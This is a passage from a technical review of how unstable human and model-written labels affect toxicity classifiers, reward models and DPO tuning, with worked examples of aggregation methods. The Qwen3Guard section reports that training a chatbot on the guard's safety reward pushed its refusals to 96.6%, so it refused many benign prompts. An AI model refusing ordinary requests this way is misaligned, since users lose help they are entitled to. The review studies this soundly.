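| Most raters saw a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Training on every rater's label made the models less confident about all kinds of pair, but it hardly helped them separate contested pairs from the rest. In theory, a model with enough data learns the share of raters who prefer each response, but these models had about ten thousand pairs and had to predict disagreement on new pairs from the text alone. The responses in a contested pair may also differ in an obvious way, such as length. If most raters elsewhere in the data preferred longer answers, the model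 will score the longer response well above the shorter one. Training a chatbot on these scores would then push it towards one side of a dispute about as strongly as towards a response that everyone preferred.

Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts both an average score and a spread for each response. On MultiPref, it matched the standard model's accuracy (66.4% against 66.3%) and better identified contested pairs, with an AUC of 0.62 against 0.46, where guessing gives 0.50. On HelpSteer2, the AUC rose from 0.48 to 0.58, and a version that predicts the whole distribution of scores reached 0.65. Even that version misses many disputes. The team used the model only to find divisive prompts in a benchmark, so its effect on a trained chatbot is unknown.

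### Tuning models on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, traced how ratings from different groups affect a language model's behaviour. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 responses came from a model without safety training, and all answered prompts related to gender. About three people rated each response.

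Ali and colleagues report that men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, and the difference is smaller than 18% suggests. If half of women would rate a response above some point on the scale, about 45% of men would. Conservative raters gave higher scores for emotional awareness than liberal raters did, and Black raters gave higher scores than white raters did.

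The team then tuned seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, mostly using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. DPO trains the language model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Its loss has the Bradley-Terry form, with the change in a response's log-probability in place of a reward score. Label flips should therefore affect DPO much as they affect a reward model, though the results are for the tuned language models themselves. Only one of the four experiments also included a method that optimises explicit rewards. That method lowered toxicity by 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, while DPO lowered it by 0.159 on the same two goals.

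GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' responses. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models tuned on men's. For emotional awareness, models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on white and Black raters' ratings differed by 0.046. Tuning on a group's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness, and tuning on its emotional awareness ratings did not significantly change toxicity.

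All three differences were statistically significant, but the tests count each of the seven language models as a repetition, and all seven were trained on the same ratings. An unusual sample of women or men would have affected all of them.

The direction of the emotional-awareness results also depends on the judge. Conservative and Black raters were more generous, and generous raters may reward weak responses. But GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness may simply be closer to that of liberal and white raters. In a check on 50 responses, though, two human experts agreed with the automated scores 85% of the time.

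### Five ways to handle disagreement

Ali and colleagues also varied how they combined the toxicity ratings before tuning. The number of labels in the table follows from the dataset's size, and the last column shows the change in toxicity compared with the untuned models.

| Rule | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
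| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | Roughly 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. This advantage does not seem to come simply from having three times as many labels, because averaging the ratings gives one label per response, as majority vote does, and still achieved about 85% of the extra reduction. This comparison is not conclusive, because DPO learns from pairs of responses and the paper does not report how many pairs each rule produced. The small amount of data probably does explain much of the poor result for unanimous responses.

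A likelier explanation is that majority voting works badly with three raters and a five-point scale. If the raters answer 2, 3 and 5, there is no majority, and breaking the tie at random keeps only one rater's answer, while averaging uses all three. That would explain why majority vote did barely better than a single rating.

Ali and colleagues take the result as evidence that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging the ratings erases the disagreement and did about as well as keeping every rating, so using everyone's answers seems to be what matters. The 53% also shouldn't be applied to yes-or-no labels from an odd number of raters, where ties cannot happen.

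A rule could make a model less toxic without making it more stable, since the rule could still produce a quite different model if new raters labeled the same responses.

A similar experiment compared answer scales. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and binary ratings by 0.198. The raters saw only the five-point scale, and the team made the other two by merging answers and, for the binary version, dropping the neutral ones. The experiment therefore shows the effect of discarding detail after the ratings are collected, but not how people would answer a yes-or-no question. Coarser scales also create more ties. If answers were spread evenly over the five points, two ratings would differ 80% of the time on the full scale but only half the time on the binary one, which could leave DPO with fewer usable pairs. The paper gives nearly identical p-values (0.0140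 and 0.0141) for the gap between five and three points and the much larger gap between five and two, so one may be a misprint.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can inject noise to control how many labels are wrong. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters. The models kept 79% to 95% of the accuracy reached without added flips. Shen and colleagues call the datasets extremely robust to noise.

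These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. Suppose a reward model is 70% accurate without added flips. If it keeps 95% of that accuracy, it falls to 66.5% and loses about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 79%, it falls to 55% and loses about three quarters. The lowest retention figure came from a seven-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. As flips increased, the probabilities implied by the scores clustered around 0.5, which is what the formula for random flips predicts.

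Wu's experiments on HH-RLHF show that a reward model's preferences can change substantially while its accuracy barely changes. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, but 11.3% of its preferences on test pairs reversed. These figures imply that about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5.2% from wrong to right. Retraining the model on unchanged labels with a different random seed would presumably also have reversed some preferences. With 30% of labels flipped, 20.4% of preferences reversed, and accuracy was still above 61%.

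Wu estimates that the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halves when 16% of labels are flipped for the smaller model (86 million parameters) and 33% for the larger (two billion). The second estimate is doubtful because, under the formula for random flips, the gap should halve by the time 25% of labels are flipped, and Wu tested no rate between 30% and 50%. The noise also strengthened the correlation between a response's length and its score, from 0.16 without added flips to 0.29 with 30% flipped, so a chatbot trained on the noisier scores might learn to write longer answers.

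*Beyond Binary Preferences* found that random label noise reduced a reward model's accuracy less on safety than on other judgments. The experiment replaced labels with random draws from a seven-step scale. Each draw has about a three in seven chance of reversing the preference, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of all preferences. This lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%, but safety accuracy only from 89.7% to 87.8%. The paper suggests that safety preferences have a clearer signal. That may be true of RewardBench's pairs but not of borderline jokes, for which raters' labels are least stable.

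### The noise that was already there

Researchers who inject flips into human labels add them to whatever errors the labels already contain. If a share e of labels is already wrong and the researchers flip a random share s, the total is

e + s − 2es

because some flips correct an existing error. Wu cites agreement of 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the raters for HH-RLHF. If both groups departed from the same settled answers independently and equally often, each would have been wrong about 24% of the time. Flipping another 30% would then bring the total to about 40%.

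This may be why reward models trained on HH-RLHF seem fragile, and Shen and colleagues also suspect that its labels are noisier to begin with. The calculation treats every disagreement as an error, but the dataset is partly about what people find harmful, so some disagreements reflect real differences of opinion. Still, human labels can already contain noise before any is added, which makes "no added noise" a misleading baseline. A model that tolerates having 30% of its labels flipped in one dataset may tolerate much less in another.

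### From reward accuracy to what the chatbot writes

Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their original labels from a large reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They flipped a known share of the labels, tuned a 770-million-parameter language model on them with DPO, and measured how often the same reward model scored the tuned model's responses above the untuned model's. The two tasks, Reddit post summarisation and helpful dialogue, did not concern offensiveness.

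Below a flip rate of 30%, each extra ten points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still helped at 45%, when the win rate was above one half. The steep fall is consistent with the error bound of Chowdhury and colleagues, under which matching noise-free labels takes about six times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 30% and 25 times as many at 40%. Gao and colleagues cite estimates that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences in one chatbot benchmark are wrong, which would put ordinary human data just below the flip rates at which the win rate falls steeply.

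Wu tested a simpler use of reward models, in which a language model writes up to 64 responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Wu then scored the picks with a reward model trained without added flips. The benefit of choosing from more responses shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%, because labels flipped half the time contain no information. Even at 50%, the noisy reward model's highest score kept rising with the number of responses, so a developer who watched only that score would think the chatbot was improving. The score rose because the highest of 64 random numbers tends to exceed the highest of eight.

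A reward model can rank most test pairs correctly and still reward the wrong response in the one kind of conversation where raters were inconsistent. Its accuracy and scores therefore do not measure how much worse the chatbot has become.

### Do errors on close pairs matter more?

Raters are probably least consistent when two responses are about equally good, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how much harm the resulting label errors do. Wu reversed every label in the 30% of training pairs whose responses had the closest scores, which changed 40% of the smaller model's preferences on test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest score gaps changed 23%. Wu concludes that errors on close pairs do far more damage than errors on pairs with large gaps.

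*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports nearly the opposite. The 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made the reward model worse, and reversing their labels improved it. The paper treats these labels as incorrect, so these are probably pairs where reward models had scored the rejected response higher, rather than close calls like Wu's.

Lin and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with Wu's. They had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less than half the time on the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time on the 20% with the largest. If the labels on close pairs are little better than random, reversing them should do little harm.

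Lin and colleagues also found that training only on pairs with large gaps improved both the reward models and the language models tuned with them. Part of the evidence is an accuracy measure calculated from the score gaps, which rises whenever a model becomes more confident. Dropping close pairs also removes many of the borderline cases that a reward model could use to learn where offence begins.

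*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulates flipped preference labels, with the probability of a flip depending on the content of the pair. As the flip rate rose, the accuracy of DPO and similar methods fell sharply. A version of DPO that also estimated each pair's chance of having been flipped lost less accuracy.

### Why random flips understate a shared shift

Gao and colleagues found that three kinds of noise did similar harm when they occurred at the same rate. In all three, the errors were independent from one pair to the next. Errors from a shared shift are not, so their harm may depend on more than the number of wrong labels.

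Suppose that 5% of training pairs offer a choice between a refusal and a careful answer to a question some people find offensive. Under the old instructions, 35% of raters prefer the refusal. New instructions stress caution, and 65% now prefer it. The change alters at least 30% of the labels on these pairs, but this can be as little as 1.5% of the whole dataset. With enough examples, the reward model learns the new majority:

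| Labels | Refusal's score minus the answer's score |
|---|---|
| Old instructions | −0.62 |
| Old instructions, with 1.5% of all labels flipped at random | −0.60 |
| New instructions | +0.62 |

The same number of changed labels has almost no effect when scattered at random, but reverses the reward model's preference when concentrated on one kind of pair. The model's accuracy on test pairs labelled under the old instructions would fall by only 1.5 percentage points. If a chatbot started out equally likely to refuse or answer a question from one of these pairs and was trained with a β of 0.5, its chance of refusing would rise from 22% under the old instructions to 78% under the new ones.

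## Are labels from language models more stable?

When a language model labels the same texts twice under the same instructions, it usually gives the same answers. The labels change much more when a team switches models or rearranges the task. Many of these changes go in one direction, so training would not average them out. The experiments that measured these changes did not train a classifier or reward model on the labels.

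### How developers use model-written labels

Guard models need more labelled examples than people can easily supply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model trained on 1.19 million examples. People labelled some of them, and several of the developers' own Qwen language models labelled others by vote. The votes reached an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled set. A strict and a lenient version of the guard then each labelled examples they had not been trained on, and the developers changed the label to "controversial" where the two versions disagreed. A larger Qwen model later corrected the remaining labels that it classified as errors.

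In preliminary tests, doubling the share of safe training examples made the guard pass some borderline texts that it had previously flagged. A labelling model that labels slightly too many texts as safe would presumably have a similar effect.

The developers also used the guard as a reward model. They trained a small chatbot to produce responses that the guard judged safe, and its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, so if the rate covers the whole set, the chatbot refused at least 135 of the benign prompts. The refusal rate fell to 5.3% when the reward also included a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing.

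*GuardTrace-VL* (2025) describes a similar vote among three models. IBM relied more on people for *Granite Guardian* (2024), although early versions of that guard model labelled further examples. Language models also commonly choose between chatbot responses in place of human raters, as Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*

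### Seven models and twelve task designs

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* is the most thorough test of how stable such labels are. Reiter, Kern and colleagues had seven language models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, label the 3,000 tweets from the screen-format experiment. They kept the definitions of hate speech and offensive language the same, but varied whether a model judged the two labels separately or together (and in which order), whether it saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. Each model ran three times under each of the 12 resulting designs.

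| Labels compared | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| Same model and design, repeated runs | 0.91 |
| Same model, different designs | 0.76 |
| Model and human majority | 0.54 |

The comparison between designs uses each model's most frequent answer over three runs, so run-to-run variation explains little of the drop from 0.91 to 0.76. Agreement between runs was generally high, but kappas for Llama 3.1 8B were as low as 0.19.

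The models' labels for individual tweets are steadier than human ones. If 30% of tweets are labelled hateful, a kappa of 0.76 means two designs disagree on about 10% of tweets. Human majority labels from two screen formats disagreed on about 20%. But the human disagreements largely cancelled out, so the share of tweets labelled hateful only ranged from about 27% to 34% across formats. The models' disagreements often did not cancel out, and their share ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and design. The choice of model accounts for much of this range, since GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%.

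A fairer way to compare models with people is to measure how much each model's rate varies between designs. The table gives this variation as standard deviations in percentage points.

| Source of labels | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| People, five screen formats | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Models, all 12 designs | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Models, six designs without confidence | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 alone, six designs without confidence (rough estimate) | 1.2 | 2.1 |

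The human and model designs were not identical. Nobody asked the human raters for their confidence, so the third row is closer to the human experiment than the second row is. Some human raters also went through a whole batch once for each question, which no model did, and each format had different human raters. Five formats are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. For hate speech, the true standard deviation for human raters could plausibly be between about 1.6 and 7.8 points, so the experiment does not establish that models are more sensitive to design than people are.

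The last row is the sum of the design choices' average effects on GPT-5.4, ignoring interactions between them. The same calculation for Mistral Large 3 gives about 7.7 points for hate speech, so sensitivity depends heavily on the model. Reiter and colleagues warn that larger models still need testing. Even with GPT-5.4, about 14% of tweets changed labels across the designs in which the model reported its confidence.

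A correction that works for one model may make another model's labels worse. Batching raised the rate of hate-speech labels for three models and lowered it for four. Testing a correction on people also can't replace testing it on models, because asking both questions together lowered the rate of offensive labels by 6.0 points among human raters but raised it by 2.7 points among the models.

### Can stated confidence find the unstable labels?

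If confidence scores identified the unstable labels, a team could send only those to people. The scores were of limited help, partly because they were unstable too. Showing the same tweets in batches lowered the average confidence in offensive-language labels by 6.6 points. Asking for confidence also changed the labels, raising the offensive-language rate by 2.3 points and lowering the hate-speech rate by 1.0 point.

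Reiter and colleagues measured the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often its label matched a second label. The gap was 5 to 6 points when the second label came from another design, 7 to 10 when it came from another run, and 16 to 22 when it came from an individual human rater. They conclude that confidence mainly reflects whether a model will repeat its label. Their figures don't quite support this, because the gap was smallest for another design rather than another run. Models may repeat their labels even more often than their confidence implies.

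Confidence partly identified the tweets whose labels changed, with AUCs ranging from 0.68 to 0.93, the highest for GPT-5.4. Low confidence can therefore suggest that a tweet is close to the model's threshold, but it can't show whether the threshold is in the right place.

### Following a written policy

Companies often want labels that follow a policy, and language models do respond to what a policy requires. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five models judge whether AI agents had acted safely. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the model. Of the 516 changed verdicts, 515 went from unsafe to safe. By contrast, human raters given a short definition of hate speech agreed with each other no better than raters who gave their own opinions.

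The team also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, and three people checked each rewrite. For four smaller models, these rewrites changed verdicts 1.1 to 7.6 percentage points more often than rerunning the original prompt did, though the smallest increase was not statistically significant. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect on some models, adding 9.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. For GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model tested, rewriting changed verdicts no more often than rerunning did.

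Real changes had a much larger effect on the judges than cosmetic ones in Weng and colleagues' figures, although they say that the judges react to both with comparable strength. They also count 31% of GPT-5.6-sol's changed verdicts as unreasonable. Those look like random flips rather than reactions to the wording, since rerunning the same prompt changed just as many verdicts.

Wording can matter more when the policy leaves room for interpretation. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve prompts with the same definition of harm. Depending on the prompt, the model labeled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful. The rates differed by up to 20.1 percentage points between prompts that had the same structure and differed only in phrasing.

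Most of this instability came from requests for copyrighted material, which made up a quarter of the test. The harmful rate for these requests varied by 39.6 points, which can account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the average rate over all six chatbots varied. Sonnet judged no response to the harassment requests harmful under any prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about offensiveness. The experiment also had no human labels to show which prompt was best.

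### A repeatable bias against "you"

A model whose labels barely change between runs can still make the same mistake each time. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance compared language models' labels with human ratings of 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments. They measured how often each labeller flagged comments that most raters had called non-toxic, and counted second-person words, such as "you" and "your", in each comment.

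| Labeller | Flagged, no second-person words | Flagged, four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

When Haiku labelled a sample again, only 2.4% of its answers changed (kappa 0.93), so rerunning it would not have exposed its bias toward flagging replies that contain "you". To test whether the pronoun itself mattered, the researchers replaced "you" with "they" in clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread, and Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. In similar replies without "you", changing "they" to "you" raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

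The bias distorts research on conversations, because replies address other people more often than opening comments do. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies according to the human labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Several obvious remedies made the distortion worse, including showing Haiku the previous comment, telling it that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, and letting it reason for longer. Giving it eight labelled examples raised its agreement with the human labels from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.27, but also increased the distortion. A team that chose its prompt by kappa would therefore have picked one that distorts this research more.

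Some of these false alarms are debatable. No rater had called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but many readers would consider it an insult. It is also arguably ruder to say this to someone than about them, so changing the pronoun may justify changing the label. That difference in rudeness can't easily explain the whole effect, because Haiku also flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

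Haiku flagged 22% of all comments and the human majority only 7.6%, and this low threshold makes the contrast with people look larger. Yue and Vance had seven language models flag about as many comments as people did. Each model was still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a non-toxic comment with at least four second-person words as one with none. Detoxify, which learned from human labels, had a ratio of 3.2, so a classifier can pick up a milder form of this bias without model-written labels.

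A classifier trained on Haiku's labels would probably learn the association, because "you" is easy to recognise. It would give non-toxic comments with many second-person words an average score near 0.5, and similar comments without them about 0.12. Guard models for chatbots may be less affected, because in a set of chatbot conversations, Haiku did not flag safe messages more often when they contained a second-person word.

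### Can models predict how people would disagree?

A model can give the same label on every run even when human raters disagree. If 60% of raters find a post hateful, a model that always answers "hateful" matches the majority, but its answer doesn't show that the other 40% disagreed. Ni and colleagues asked models to predict the share of raters who would choose each answer, using five datasets that covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. They compared conventional chat models with reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

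On texts that divided raters, the reasoning models predicted the split better than their conventional counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Asking conventional models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons. In 85% of 40 manually reviewed cases where the two kinds of model gave different predictions, the reasoning model's prediction was based on everyone applying the guidelines in the same way, while the conventional model's took people's different backgrounds into account.

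For hate speech, the difference was small. Without labelled examples, reasoning models were off by an average of about 22 percentage points on divided posts, and conventional models that reasoned step by step were off by about 21. A constant guess of 50% would have done better than both. Between a third and a half of raters held the minority view on each of these posts, so that guess could never be off by more than 17 points. The models had no information that the posts had been selected for disagreement, but a model that labels training data would lack that information too.

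On a random sample of hate-speech posts, a small model trained on human ratings predicted how raters split better than any of the language models did. Those language models date from around early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Running a model several times is a poor way to estimate human disagreement. In 98% of comparisons on divided texts, asking a model directly for a percentage gave better predictions than sampling ten answers and counting them.

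### One threshold in many datasets

Cost is a strong argument for model-written labels. Ghafouri and colleagues assume 50 cents for a human rating, while GPT-5.4 labelled a tweet for about 0.14 cents. Fatigue also doesn't affect a model's labels over a batch of 50 tweets, and a policy change can take effect immediately. If a company wants its own rule applied consistently, and has checked the model's labels against those of people who understand the rule, a good model may well produce better labels than three crowd workers.

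A model's threshold for offensiveness can carry over to every classifier or reward model trained on its labels. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini labelled 748 texts hateful that people had labelled non-hateful, and only 270 non-hateful that people had labelled hateful. A classifier trained on GPT-5-mini's labels would tend to be stricter than one trained on the human labels. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes research in which models' biases kept the same direction across datasets and prompts.

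More runs would not help. In the experiment by Reiter and colleagues, the hate-speech rate varied by 0.4 percentage points between runs, 5.7 between designs and 6.9 between models (all standard deviations). Someone who picks one model and one design at random therefore gets a rate with a standard deviation of

√(0.4² + 5.7² + 6.9²) ≈ 9.0 points

Repeating that choice a hundred times removes only the first term and leaves about 9.0. Averaging the rates from three models, each with its own design, would reduce that to about 5.2, but only if their errors are independent. The bias against "you" appeared in all seven models that Yue and Vance tested, so a vote among them would not remove it. Qwen3Guard's labels came from models of a single family, which probably share more errors than unrelated models do.

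If two companies label their data with the same language model, their datasets can agree because they contain the same errors. A test set labelled by that model would then give both companies' classifiers higher scores for reproducing those errors, much as Perspective was once used to evaluate models trained on its own scores. Human rater pools have shared biases too, but two companies that hire different people under different instructions will usually get different biases.

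The low cost also makes these shifts easier to find. Three runs of GPT-5.4 over the 3,000 tweets cost $12.33 with tweets shown one at a time and about $3 in batches, so a team can afford to compare several designs and models before it labels a large dataset. People still have to decide where the threshold should be, since the comparison only shows how far it moves.

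## Which ways of producing a single label limit the instability?

Every common way of combining ratings reduces random label flips, but only some correct for strict or lenient raters, and none can detect a shift that all the raters share. Methods that estimate each rater's reliability can underrate people who consistently hold a minority view, as if they were careless. Most comparisons of methods on offensiveness data measure how well each one matches a presumed correct label, and few measure how many labels would change if different people did the rating.

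### Votes and averages

Majority vote gives every rater the same weight, which is the best rule if all raters are equally accurate, make mistakes independently and see about as many toxic texts as harmless ones. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) derives how much rater noise a dataset can contain before majority vote stops being optimal.

When raters choose between two answers, averaging their answers and applying a threshold of one half gives the same label as majority vote. A different threshold only changes which comments have the least stable labels. If a team labels a comment toxic whenever at least two of five raters say so, the labels most likely to change with a new panel are those of comments that about 31% of people find toxic, rather than 50% as under majority vote. Averaging is more useful on graded scales, as *On the Challenges of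 Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) notes, and it did better than majority vote on the five-point ratings of Ali and colleagues.

A team can also keep only the items on which raters were unanimous. These labels rarely reverse, but which items are kept depends partly on luck. If 80% of people find a comment offensive, five raters will all call it offensive 33% of the time and will almost never all call it inoffensive. A second panel would therefore usually drop the comment but hardly ever reverse its label. The rule also changes the mix of texts. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), raters were unanimous on about 43% of tweets. A majority found 31% of all the tweets offensive, but only 19% of the unanimous ones, so a classifier trained on those would get a smaller share of offensive examples and none that divided the raters.

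Adding raters has a predictable benefit. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.36, the average alpha in *ModelCitizens*, the formula gives a reliability of 0.63 for three raters, 0.74 for five and 0.85 for ten. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that datasets with combined labels should report the reliability of both the combined label and a single rating. The combined figure predicts agreement only with another panel from the same pool under the same instructions, not with a panel drawn from a different pool or asked a different question.

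### Dawid-Skene step by step

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to combine conflicting patient records when nobody knew the true answer. Their method alternates between estimating the labels and grading the raters:

1. Start with provisional labels, such as the majority votes.
2. From these, estimate how common toxic comments are. For each rater, estimate how often they answer "toxic" when the provisional label is toxic and when it is not.
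3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each comment is toxic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In the earlier example, two of five raters called "You're being ridiculous" toxic. Suppose the same five people have rated 1,000 comments and the method ends up labeling 200 of them toxic.

| Rater | Said "toxic" on the 200 toxic comments | Said "toxic" on the other 800 | Answer on this comment |
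|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (each) | 180 (90%) | 80 (10%) | Toxic |
| C, D and E (each) | 100 (50%) | 160 (20%) | Not toxic |

The majority label is "not toxic". Dawid-Skene starts from the overall odds that a comment is toxic and multiplies them by the evidence in each answer:

odds = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.1)² × (0.5 / 0.8)³ ≈ 4.9

The probability that the comment is toxic is therefore 83%, and the label becomes "toxic". The three "not toxic" answers are weak evidence because those raters miss half of all toxic comments. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter work through a similar case in which the majority's answer has only an 11% chance of being correct.

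The method assumes that each comment has one correct label and that raters err independently of one another. It has no outside source of truth, so it treats an error that most raters share as correct. If most of them misread a dialect, the method will assign high error rates to the few who understand it.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) assumes that a rater either gives the correct label or answers from a personal habit that ignores the text. With two labels, this is another way to describe the same error rates. Under this model, Rater A gives the correct label 80% of the time and otherwise guesses evenly. Rater C gives the correct label 30% of the time and says "toxic" in 29% of the remaining cases.

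### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

The Measuring Hate Speech project estimates how strict each rater is. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had 11,143 American crowd workers answer ten graded questions about comments from a set of 50,070. They combined the answers with a Rasch model, a type of model from educational testing:

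ln(P(label k) / P(label k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to score highly on the question, α is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching label k from the one below. Given the sign of α, a larger value makes a rater less willing to choose the more hateful label, so high "severity" means leniency towards the comment.

For one yes-or-no question, the model reduces to

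P("toxic") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − α)))

The estimate of θ is the value at which the expected number of "toxic" answers equals the observed number. In the example, each of the five raters called 260 of the 1,000 comments toxic, so they all have the same α, and the adjustment leaves the comment at 40%. If A and B were instead typical raters (α = 0) and the other three were lenient (α = 1.5), the estimate of θ would be 0.45, which means that 61% of typical raters would call the comment toxic.

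| Who said "toxic" and who didn't | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Severity adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful raters did, three erratic ones didn't | Not toxic | Toxic (83%) | Not toxic (40%) |
| Two erratic raters did, one erratic and two careful ones didn't | Not toxic | Not toxic (1%) | Not toxic (40%) |
| Two typical raters did, three lenient ones didn't | Not toxic | Toxic (72%) | Toxic (61%) |

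The last Dawid-Skene figure assumes that typical raters call 80% of toxic comments and 10% of other comments toxic, while lenient raters call 47% and 2% toxic. Dawid-Skene takes into account which raters said "toxic", whereas the Rasch model uses only how many did and how strict the panel was. The Dawid-Skene percentage is the chance that the one correct label is "toxic", while the severity-adjusted percentage is the share of typical raters who would choose that label.

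Kennedy and colleagues gave each rater 20 new comments and six from a shared reference set, so that they could compare raters who saw different comments. They sent each new comment to four raters. They report a reliability of 94% for the hate-speech scores, partly because they deliberately included many very hateful and many supportive comments, and widely spread scores are easier to tell apart. If the true scores were half as spread out and the errors stayed the same, the reliability would be about 80%.

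The model uses a single value, α, for a rater's strictness about every kind of comment. That can't describe the conservative raters in the study by Sap and colleagues, who were lenient about anti-Black posts and strict about African American English. The model also measures strictness only relative to the other raters, so it can't detect that a whole pool is lenient. The possible gain is moderate. In POPQUORN, personal strictness seemed to make up about a quarter of the variation left after accounting for the text, so removing all of it would make three raters about as good as four.

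### Which method matches the presumed truth?

On tasks with known answers, the more elaborate methods do slightly better. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on six datasets, none of them about offensiveness. Rasch-type models recovered the labels best on four, but only slightly better than the next-best method. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) trained classifiers on simulated votes. With three votes per item, weighting raters by reliability did no better than majority vote. With seven, it did 0.6 points better, and Dawid-Skene added another 0.6.

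The benefit is harder to find for offensiveness. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) trained classifiers on POPQUORN ratings combined by majority vote or MACE, or left uncombined. It compared the classifiers' predictions with the answers of people who had supplied no training labels, and found no significant differences for offensiveness.

Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, compared majority labels with the label that the fewest raters had chosen. In one dataset on sexism, this minority rule raised the share of sexist posts in the test data from 31.5% to 34.3%. Between models trained on the two sets of labels, the share of posts classified as sexist differed by 12 points for BERT and 20 for RoBERTa. Pandya and colleagues attribute this to models amplifying bias in the labels. But the minority rule had reversed about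 a third of the labels, in both directions, so the training sets differed much more than the small change in the overall share suggests. The rule would also be very unstable, because one dissenter decides the label when the other raters agree. With five raters, a post that 10% of people find sexist would be labelled sexist 40% of the time.

### Does majority vote silence minority values?

HateXplain is a dataset of about 20,000 posts that three raters each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Raters split only between hate speech and offensive on 42.6% of the disputed test posts. They conclude that disagreement concentrates at this boundary, but their significance test supports a slightly different claim, that raters disagree more often on posts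 labelled offensive (67.9%) than on posts labelled hate speech (50.5%) or normal (35.5%). Some of that difference is unsurprising, since "offensive" sits between the other two categories.

The team then trained three versions of BERT, using majority labels, soft labels or a separate output for each of 106 raters.

| Training labels | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong on hate/offensive disputes |
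|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
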